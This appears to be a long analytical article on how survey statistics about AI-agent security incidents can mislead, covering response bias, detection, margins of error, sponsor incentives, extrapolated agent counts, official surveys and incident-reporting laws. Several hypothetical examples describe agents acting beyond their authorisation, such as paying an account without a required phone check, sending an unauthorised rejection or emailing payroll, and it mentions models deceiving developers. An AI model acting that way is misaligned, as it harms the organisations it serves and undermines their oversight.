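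Florêncio and Herley point out that if 1% of people are victims and another 1% make up incidents, up to half the reports in a survey may be invented. People can also answer "yes" wrongly without lying. Florêncio and Herley note that vague categories encourage people to include experiences the researchers didn't mean, such as reporting a dispute with an online merchant as fraud. Similarly, a security manager who remembers a colleague pasting customer data into a chatbot might report it as an incident with an agent.

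Contradictory answers in VentureBeat's survey suggest that such confusion is common. About 34 respondents said every agent had its own identity, but VentureBeat placed only 22 organisations in that category. The other 12 or so apparently also said that some of their agents share credentials.

One can turn the formula around to correct a published figure:

p = (share saying yes − f) ÷ (s − f)

In VentureBeat's sample, 18% reported a confirmed incident. If 80% of affected organisations say yes (s) and 10% of unaffected ones do (f), the true share is 11%. If only half of the affected organisations say yes and no unaffected ones do, the true share is 36%. None of the sponsors has published an estimate of s or f. A survey firm could get rough estimates by calling back a few dozen respondents, asking for the date and details of the event, and checking some of the "no" answers against company records.

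### What nobody noticed

People can report only the incidents that somebody noticed. A company that has 10 incidents and notices 90% of them reports 9, while a company that has 20 and notices 30% reports 6. The second company looks safer, even though it has twice as many incidents and worse oversight.

A yes/no question partly hides this difference, because both of these companies would almost certainly say yes. Detection matters more when incidents are few. If a company has k incidents and notices each with probability d, the chance that it notices at least one is

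1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

| Invented group of companies | Incidents per company | Chance of noticing each | Share that can say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good oversight | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Poor oversight | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Poor oversight, more incidents | 2 | 30% | 51% |
| Poor oversight, many incidents | 20 | 30% | 99.9% |

Every company in the table had an incident, so the correct figure in each row is 100%. Yet the group with two incidents per company appears just over half as affected as the group with one incident per company and good oversight.

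Respondents rarely seem to consider that they may have missed incidents. In EMA's survey, just over a third of organisations knew of no out-of-scope action by an agent and only 1% were unsure, according to TechInformed. Yet 46% couldn't easily reconstruct a month of one agent's activity. Seven of the 202 organisations most often first learned of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner, according to Mascellino, and an organisation in that position has little basis for saying that no incidents occurred.

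### One answer for a hundred agents

Even if organisations detected every incident, the share reporting one would depend on how many agents they run as well as how reliable those agents are, so it can rise while agents get safer. A company with 10 agents, each with an independent 2% chance of causing an incident in a year, has an 18% chance of at least one incident that year. If it expands to 50 agents and halves the risk of each to 1%, that chance rises to 39%.

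The number of agents varies enough between adopters to matter when interpreting self-reported incident figures. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that more than 43% of EMA's respondents ran between six and 20 agents, and nearly 40% ran more than 20.

Dividing incidents by the number of agents would be better, but one agent may pay ten invoices a month and another ten thousand. Dividing by the number of actions would be better still, but a survey respondent is unlikely to know how many actions their organisation's agents took.

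### What sample size can tell

Survey reports often give the number of respondents as a sign of quality. For a random sample of n organisations, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| Survey | Respondents | Result | Margin if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | 107 | 54% | ±9 points |
| EMA | 202 | 65% | ±7 points |
| Gravitee | 750 | 88% | ±2 points |
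| IBM | 3,221 | 80% | ±1 point |

The margins of error measure chance variation in which organisations are selected, when each has a known chance of selection. In an opt-in sample, that chance is unknown, and the formula doesn't account for companies that never saw the invitation or ignored it. VentureBeat acknowledges that its sample is self-selected, not a probability sample, and calls the result directional. Its margin is the widest of the four, but its figure is not necessarily the least trustworthy.

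Collecting more replies doesn't correct the estimate if those who had incidents are more likely to respond. In the example with 120 replies, the estimate was 33% with a margin of about 8 points, so the interval ran from 25% to 42% and missed the true 20%. With 12,000 replies and the same response rates, the estimate would still be 33% but the margin would be less than one point, which would make the survey firm much more confident in the wrong figure.

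### Do shared credentials go with more incidents?

Comparing two groups within one survey avoids some of these problems, because both groups answered the same question at the same time. In VentureBeat's survey, 47 of 74 organisations where agents share credentials (63.5%) reported an incident or near miss, compared with 9 of 22 where every agent has its own identity (40.9%). VentureBeat wrote that the 23-point difference "suggests significance".

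The standard error of the difference is

√(0.635 × 0.365 ÷ 74 + 0.409 × 0.591 ÷ 22) = 0.119

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 23 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 46 points. The data are consistent with anything from no difference to a very large one. If one of the nine affected organisations with separate identities had answered "no", the interval would run from about 4 to 50 points, and many readers would call the result significant. Because one person's answer could change the conclusion, the survey can't securely establish whether there is a difference.

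The 12 respondents who gave contradictory answers matter more. If VentureBeat had accepted their claim that every agent has its own identity, it would have counted them in the other group. The gap between the groups could then have been anywhere from 49 points in the same direction to 5 points in the opposite direction, depending on how those 12 answered the incident question.

Company size and detection also complicate the comparison. A company with 100 agents is more likely than one with five to have some that share a login, and also more likely to have had an incident, whether or not the sharing caused it. But VentureBeat notes that shared credentials make it hard to tell which agent did what, so organisations that share them may miss more incidents, and the true gap may be wider than the published one. There are good technical reasons to give each agent its own identity, and this comparison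 adds a little support for doing so, but it does not measure the benefit.

### What a sponsor can choose

Companies that sell agent security or governance products have an interest in high incident figures. In a February press release, Gravitee reported that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an incident, then described its own platform for managing agents. VentureBeat's respondents who had been affected by an incident were three times as likely to be planning a purchase as those who had not, so sellers gain if more managers believe they have been affected.

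A sponsor's interest can shape a survey's result without anyone inventing data. The sponsor may choose a wording that includes suspected events or near misses. The same answers to VentureBeat's survey give 54% with near misses included and 18% without them. The sponsor may also recruit from a panel of people already worried about agents.

Finally, the sponsor chooses which result to headline. If a survey asked 160 people 12 yes/no questions, and the true share answering yes was exactly 50% for every question, the highest of the 12 results would still be about 56% on average, by chance. The true shares for real questions differ far more than that, so choosing the most alarming result has a much larger effect.

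None of this proves a figure false. NeuralTrust, itself a security company, published the lowest incident share, and Gravitee's later research put the share at about half rather than 88%. Respondents also have interests. A manager, for example, may not want to admit that her department paid a fraudster. Florêncio and Herley quote researchers who warn that organisations that collect security statistics may benefit from under-reporting as well as over-reporting.

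In its article on IBM's survey, Market Business News treats the 80% figure as evidence of what executives at the sampled organisations experienced, not as an incident rate for every company. It notes that IBM sells AI technology and consulting, and that nobody independently audited the reported failures.

Florêncio and Herley would give no weight to a survey whose sponsor doesn't disclose its methods. That standard is right for estimating a rate but too strict for learning what kinds of incident occur, because a poorly documented survey can still uncover a real incident.

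### How repetition changes a number

Gravitee and others described the company's 88% figure in more alarming terms as they repeated it. The question comes from CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), and the March wording from Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026).

| Date | Where | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Survey question | Experienced or suspected a security or data privacy incident related to AI agents |
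| February 2026 | Gravitee's first release | Experienced or suspected such an incident |
| March 2026 | Gravitee's release on separate industries | Over 80% in all major industries "admit to AI-related data leaks" |
| April 2026 | VentureBeat article | 88% "reported AI agent security incidents" |

In March, Gravitee itself dropped the word "suspected" from its description of the incidents. A manager who suspected a privacy incident in December, then found that nothing had happened, would be counted among those who had admitted to data leaks.

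The VentureBeat article credits the 88% to Gravitee, as does OODA Loop, which reproduces the passage. But VentureBeat also ran a separate survey of 108 organisations for the article, and the headline ends with "VentureBeat survey finds". Anyone who takes the source from the headline will credit the 88% to VentureBeat, and might then cite Gravitee as independent confirmation.

Even the number of respondents behind the 88% figure is unclear. Gravitee's releases describe a survey of 750 senior technology staff, while VentureBeat attributes the figure to a survey of 919 executives and practitioners. Shadow AI Watch, a small website, says that these were two surveys, one of executives and one of technical staff. If so, the 88% probably comes from the survey of 750, since Gravitee's first release and CSO Online both attribute it to that group.

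IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* and SecureWorld both make the same mistake as TechFinitive by presenting EMA's figure of 29% with measurable impact as a share of only the affected organisations. Readers could suspect the mistake from SecureWorld's own summary, because if 29% of the affected organisations suffered an impact and 36% had a near miss, the other 35% would have had neither. IT Brew also quotes EMA's report, which calls the combined figure a "65% incident rate" although more than half of it is near misses.

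Summarising several answers in one phrase can also mislead. Cequence Security says that the two-thirds of organisations without least privilege run their agents on broad standing permissions. According to SecureWorld, that group includes nearly 11% of organisations that give agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them, and almost 9% that have no consistent process. Only 7.9% grant broad access that they rarely or never review.

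### From 750 answers to 1.5 million agents

Gravitee also used its survey to estimate that 1.5 million AI agents in the US and UK were "at risk of going rogue". According to CSO Online, the calculation began with the average number of agents at respondents' companies, 36.9, and government estimates that 77,000 businesses in the US and 8,250 in the UK have at least 250 employees.

(77,000 + 8,250) × 36.9 = 3.1 million agents

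The second step multiplies this total by the share of agents that companies don't monitor or secure:

3.1 million × 47% = 1.5 million

CSO Online gives the unmonitored share as 53%, not 47%. The lower figure is probably right, because it yields 1.5 million and because the five industry figures in Gravitee's March release range from 42% to 50%. The 53% may be the share that companies do monitor. A security trainer told CSO Online that the true unmonitored share must be even higher than 53%, so he was probably responding to a mistaken figure.

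Florêncio and Herley's warning about extreme answers applies to the first step. Each of the 750 respondents stands for about 114 businesses, so every agent a respondent claims adds about 114 to the total. If the questionnaire allowed it and one respondent claimed 10,000 agents, that answer alone would account for 1.1 million of the 3.1 million. Publishing the median beside the mean would show how much the total depends on a few large answers, but CSO Online gives only the mean.

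The multiplication also assumes that the respondents' companies are typical of all 85,250. If the survey reached mainly companies that already use agents, and only 60% of large businesses do, the total falls to 1.9 million agents, about 0.9 million of them unmonitored. The 60% is hypothetical, but the published figures don't rule it out.

The 47% average seems to give every company equal weight, however many agents each has. If one company has 10 agents, 8 of them unmonitored, and another has 190, 19 of them unmonitored, the unmonitored shares are 80% and 10%, and their average is 45%. Applying that average to all 200 agents gives 90 unmonitored agents, but the actual number is 27. The error would go the other way if the company with more agents had the larger unmonitored share.

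Respondents also had to know how many agents their companies had, including the unmonitored ones. In EMA's survey, 47% lacked a reliable inventory. Respondents are most likely to leave out unmonitored agents, so the estimate could be too low as well as too high.

Finally, an unmonitored agent is not necessarily about to go rogue. One that sorts calendar invitations has an oversight gap, but it can do little damage.

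Press coverage sometimes presents extrapolated totals as counts. IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) says that large companies "have deployed" more than 3 million agents. Gravitee's June release, *More AI agents now work in the US economy than there are* (2026), gives a new total of 7.2 million. Mitchell (2026), in *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns*, writes that respondents "reported" 7,239,650 agents. If the 750 respondents had reported that many, their companies would have had an average of 9,653 each. The number must be another extrapolation, despite its apparent precision.

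Mitchell's headline relies on the 2.4 million agents that Gravitee classes as fully autonomous, meaning they can decide and act without approval. An agent can act without approval and still be supervised. For example, someone might watch an agent that pays invoices and be able to stop its payments without approving each one.

Gravitee's earlier and later figures are also hard to reconcile. If every company had 36.9 agents with equal and independent risks, an 88% share of companies with incidents would imply a yearly risk of about 5.6% per agent. If Gravitee used the same number of businesses in June, the average had grown to about 85 agents per company, and at that risk 99% of companies would have an incident each year. Gravitee's later share of about half implies a yearly risk of 0.8% per agent, so the risk per agent would have had to fall to about a seventh of its earlier level in under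 a year.

### Do the surveys agree?

Each of these surveys is imperfect, but so many of them find incidents that together they are good evidence that incidents happen at more than a handful of companies. That agreement doesn't support any particular percentage.

The surveys report different percentages. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published results from two surveys five days apart. In its survey for Zenity, 47% of respondents reported an incident, compared with 65% in its survey for Token Security. If both samples had been random, the margin of error for the difference would have been about 7 points, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the 18-point gap.

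Agreement between surveys wouldn't prove that they are accurate, since they can share the same error. Florêncio and Herley give the example of surveys of sexual behaviour. In several countries, men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners, although the two averages must be equal in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. Someone who saw only the men's answers would find that the surveys agreed, but on a wrong number. Most of the discrepancy comes from a few men who claim very many partners. Answers to a yes/no question can't be distorted in this way, but incident surveys could still agree on a wrong figure if they shared a bias in who replies or a habit of counting suspicions as incidents.

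Averaging surveys doesn't remove a bias they share. If ten surveys all overstate the true rate by 15 points, and each also has a random error of about 20 points, averaging them reduces the random error to about 6 points but leaves the 15-point overstatement unchanged. The incident figures in the earlier tables average 56%, but that average is not a sound estimate of how many adopters have had an incident.

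### What the figures are good for

Surveys can show that a kind of failure exists outside the few companies whose failures make the news. VentureBeat's 19 confirmed incidents could all be mistakes only if about 18% of respondents had wrongly answered yes. That much error is conceivable for a vague question about suspicions, but hard to believe for one about confirmed incidents. Surveys can also suggest what to investigate, such as agents that keep their credentials after a pilot ends.

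Comparisons within one survey are useful when the groups are large enough and similar in other respects. The credentials comparison meets neither condition. It could have been informative if the smaller group had contained 220 organisations instead of 22 and the survey had recorded how many agents each organisation had.

Repeated surveys can show change if the wording and the mix of respondents stay the same. The same bias then affects every wave, so the direction of change may be right even if the level is wrong. In practice, the wording and the mix often change. VentureBeat found OpenAI's security controls in use at 26% of organisations in April and May and 51% in June, but it worded the question differently each time. Technology companies made up 53% of its sample from January to March and 23% in June.

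That earlier survey also shows how unstable results from small survey waves can be. The share of respondents who considered the ability to audit agents a top concern went from 50% in January to 28% in February and 65% in March. VentureBeat attributes this to teams rushing to deploy agents and then realising they had no records. But the three waves had 38, 50 and 20 respondents, and different people giving different answers would explain the swings at least as well.

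VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain* later put the share with an incident or near miss at 53%, against 54% in June. If the later wave was about the same size as June's, these similar figures are consistent with a real change of 13 points in either direction, even if both samples were random.

Researchers could build a more useful series by asking the same few hundred organisations the same question every six months, along with how many agents each one has. They would also need to ask how each organisation discovered its incidents. Otherwise, a rise in reported incidents could mean either that agents were failing more often or that alerts had improved.

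## What official statistics and reporting duties can add

Government statisticians already run repeated surveys about events that businesses would rather not discuss. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office publish one on cyber attacks every year. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers 2,112 businesses, as well as charities and educational institutions. Statisticians could use the same method to measure incidents with AI agents, which this survey doesn't measure.

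### How the UK survey finds its respondents

The research firm Ipsos did the interviews between August and December 2025. Its sampling frame, the list meant to cover the whole population, was a commercial database of UK businesses. Ipsos drew 60,011 businesses at random within groups set by size, sector and region, removed unusable records, and tried to contact 29,240. Interviewers rang each business at least seven times, at different times of day, unless it took part, refused or proved ineligible first. They asked for the senior person most responsible for cyber security. Of the businesses that took part, 96% did so by phone.

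Firms with fewer than ten employees make up 81% of UK businesses with staff, so a simple random sample would have included hardly any large ones. Ipsos therefore interviewed more large businesses than their share of the population, then weighted their answers down from 7% of the interviews to 1% of the result. This weighting makes the 2,112 interviews only as precise as about 1,376 from a simple random sample, which raises the margin of error on a result of 50% from 2.1 to 2.6 points.

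Ipsos also tested the new questions in long interviews with eight organisations, then piloted the questionnaire on 22. Respondents didn't understand "pseudonymisation", so Ipsos removed the word. "Agent" and "out of scope" would need the same testing. After the fieldwork, researchers looked for implausible numbers, listened to recordings of five interviews and changed the data for two organisations. These checks could have caught a single respondent claiming 10,000 agents.

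The DSIT technical report lists three common faults in other cyber security surveys. Some cover only larger organisations with security or IT staff, some include so many countries that few respondents are from the UK, and some use online-only or partly representative samples. Most of the agent surveys have at least the first fault, since they question IT and security professionals.

The UK survey's weakness is its low response rate. Only 7% of the businesses Ipsos tried took part, or 13% after adjusting for unusable numbers and ineligible firms, down from 27% in 2020. DSIT notes that a low response rate does not necessarily bias the results, and that past research, mostly on consumers, found only a weak link between response rates and bias. But even a modest bias would matter. If businesses that had experienced an attack were a fifth more likely to take part than others, a published figure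 of 43% would correspond to a true share of 39%, which is outside the margin of error. The bias could also run the other way, since badly hit organisations may avoid the survey.

The businesses are still chosen at random, so those already worried about the subject can't volunteer to take part. Ipsos knows the size, sector and region of the businesses that didn't answer, so it can correct for differences between them and those that did on these characteristics, but not for any difference in how many attacks they had.

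### What the 43% counts

The survey found that 43% of businesses had identified a cyber breach or attack in the past twelve months. Interviewers read out a list of events and asked whether any had happened, "even if they ended up having no impact on you", so a fraudulent email that an employee deleted counts. Phishing, meaning fraudulent emails or websites, affected 38% of businesses, and about half of the businesses with any breach or attack had experienced only phishing.

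The same interviews give very different figures under narrower definitions. The second and fourth rows below combine two of DSIT's published percentages.

| What counts | Share of businesses |
|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, including failed attempts | 43% |
| Any breach or attack other than phishing | About 21% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% |
| A breach or attack with a negative outcome, such as lost data or money | About 8% |
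| A cyber crime other than phishing | 3% |

The gap between the UK survey's 43% and the higher figures from Token Security (65%) and Gravitee (88%) does not show that agents cause more trouble than hackers. The UK figure mainly describes very small firms, many of which use no AI. Among large businesses it is 69%, higher than Token Security's figure. The UK survey also counts phishing attempts by outsiders, which are different from out-of-scope actions by a company's own agent. It would count the fraudulent bearings email even if nobody acted on it.

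One question for businesses that had been attacked was how often they had paid attackers because of false information, such as a fake invoice. The bearings manufacturer in the invoice case would include its payment in its answer, but the answer wouldn't show whether an agent or a clerk had made the payment.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, reviewed the survey in March 2026. Its review, *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), calls the statistics clear and insightful but criticises how they present uncertainty. The regulator found the material on confidence intervals and representativeness too complex, and asked DSIT to state margins of error plainly and show population sizes next to them. It also recommended a shorter bulletin.

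That criticism concerns how DSIT presents its results, not how it sampled businesses. Its summary equates 43% to about 612,000 businesses without giving a range. A clearer summary would say the share is probably between 40% and 46%, or roughly 575,000 to 649,000 of the UK's 1.42 million businesses with employees, before allowing for any bias in who replied. The review ended only a month before publication, so DSIT expects to make most of the changes next year.

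### The 24% with security measures for AI

The 2025/2026 survey was the first in the series to include questions about AI. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of adopting them, and 6% were actively considering it. Interviewers asked only this 31% whether they had cyber security practices to manage the risks of AI, and 24% of those asked said yes.

The 24% is therefore neither a share of all businesses nor a share of AI users. As a share of all businesses it is

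0.31 × 0.24 = 7%

About a fifth of the group had not started using AI and may have had nothing to protect yet. Even if every "yes" came from a business that had already adopted AI, only about 35% of adopters would have such practices, and the true share could be much lower. The question covered tools from ChatGPT to machine learning, so a rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot would be enough for a "yes".

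### How unusual agent users are

The US Census Bureau sends a much larger survey to about 1.2 million businesses and asks each to respond once every twelve weeks for a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI supplement to this survey, which covers employers of all sizes outside farming. About 117,000 businesses answered the supplement, a response rate of around 10%.

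About 18% of firms were using AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17% to 20% between December and May. By July it was 21.7%, according to an analysis by the office-space company WeWork that appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. TechInformed cites a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that puts the share at just over 21% in the second quarter. Comparisons with earlier years need care because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

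The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey in which 86% of 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs support programme for small businesses used AI in August, about four times the figure above. Owners who join such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most, and the questions may also have differed.

The Census figure also limits what the agent surveys can imply about US firms as a whole. If every AI-using firm ran agents and 65% of them had an incident, the rate in Token Security's survey, about 14% of all US firms would be affected. Fewer firms must have agents than use AI, since most of the AI use in the Census supplement was for tasks such as writing, searching and analysing documents.

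*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more often. The paper also finds that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, so at least 5% of firms had workers using AI but reported no use in a business function. Some agents could go unreported in the same way, so a survey should not rely entirely on a firm's official answer about adoption.

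Official figures can also correct sellers' extrapolations. Gravitee's method implies about 304,000 agents at large UK businesses, but only 45% of large businesses in the UK survey had adopted any AI tools. If Gravitee's average number of agents per company holds only for companies that use AI, the UK total falls to about 137,000. The 45% figure comes from 155 interviews, so its margin of error is at least 8 percentage points.

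Neither government survey has a question about incidents with agents. The UK list of breaches includes staff opening files without authority, but respondents would have to report an agent doing so under "any other types", and they might not think to. The U.S. Census Bureau's filing *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025) lists new questions on business functions, AI techniques and employees' use of AI, but none on failures.

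### Who has to report what

Laws that require organisations to report incidents could provide a count of those incidents without a survey. The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York each require such reports, but none was written to count everyday failures.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Adopters of high-risk systems, to the provider first and then to others including the authorities, immediately | Serious incident | Nothing automatically |
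| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities, normally within 15 days | Serious incident | Nothing automatically |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Critical safety incident | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state, within 72 hours | Critical safety incident, on a definition close to California's | An annual report by a new state office |

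Under the EU AI Act, a provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary invoice processing. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

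It will also be some time before these duties apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The two American laws concern frontier models, the ones trained with the most computing power. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows on 1 January 2027. California requires reports only for deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's Medicare breach might not have qualified, since nobody was hurt.

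Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier's genuine new account without waiting for the required phone call. The manufacturer doesn't have to report this under any of these laws, because the system isn't high-risk, the company isn't a frontier developer, and the payment caused no harm.

Even a high-risk system could act out of scope without anyone having to report it. For example, the manufacturer might have a hiring agent that is only allowed to rank applicants, but it sends one of them a rejection. If the recruiter would have rejected her anyway, this is probably not a serious incident. If the agent rejected her because of her ethnicity, the manufacturer would have to tell the provider and the authorities. If a recruiter noticed the problem and stopped the email, it would be a near miss, which also needs no report.

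EU data-protection law covers more adopters because it applies regardless of the technology they use. An organisation must notify its regulator of a personal-data breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An agent that emails the payroll to a supplier could trigger this duty. The organisation must describe the data, the people affected and the likely consequences, but it doesn't have to state whether an agent or a clerk sent the email.

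Even full compliance with all these laws would therefore produce only a count of a few severe events, without the number of agents that could have caused them. Article 26 of the EU law also requires adopters of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, which could help researchers more than the reports themselves.

### A better measurement

A statistical office could combine the UK survey's sampling with better questions and a check of records. It would draw businesses at random from a register, include extra large ones, and weight the results. Interviewers would then ask, in this order:

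1. Does the business use AI agents, according to a short definition with two examples? If so, how many, and does that number come from an inventory or a guess?
2. In the past twelve months, did any agent do something that nobody had intended or authorised, even if it did no harm? How many times?
3. How many of those actions did someone stop or reverse before they did harm?
4. How many did harm, and what kind?
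5. How did the business find out about each kind?

Asking first how many agents a business has lets analysts exclude businesses with none and compare those with similar numbers. The next three questions cover out-of-scope actions, near misses and harm separately. Any out-of-scope actions not counted as near misses or harm were harmless ones that nobody caught, such as the payment to the genuine new account.

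The main difficulty is finding enough agent users. If a third of the UK's AI-using businesses ran agents, a survey of 2,112 businesses would include only about 150 of them, and the margin of error for their answers would be at least 8 percentage points. The Census Bureau's AI supplement had about 117,000 respondents, with 18% using AI. If a third of those ran agents, the supplement would reach around 7,000 agent users. Adding a few questions about agents to it would give a far larger random sample of agent users than any of the surveys described earlier.

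The office would then check the records of a random subsample, including businesses that reported nothing. Suppose 600 agent users take part, of which 120 (20%) report an out-of-scope action and 480 don't. Checkers examine 60 businesses from each group. They confirm the action at 48 of the 60 that said yes, and find an unreported one at 9 of the 60 that said no. The corrected share is

20% × 48/60 + 80% × 9/60 = 16% + 12% = 28%

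The margin of error is about 8 points, and most of it comes from the businesses that said no, because they are the larger group. Dividing the same 120 checks between 100 businesses that said no and 20 that said yes would cut the margin to about 7 points. The office should therefore check mostly businesses that believe nothing happened. It could run the timed test of stopping an agent during the same visits.

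Many businesses would refuse to open their records. In the UK survey, 61% agreed that researchers could contact them again for an interview, but a request to inspect payments is more intrusive. Those with the worst records may also be the most likely to decline. Checkers could ask for less by focusing on one kind of risky action. At the manufacturer, they could list every change to a supplier's bank details over the year and look for a matching phone call.
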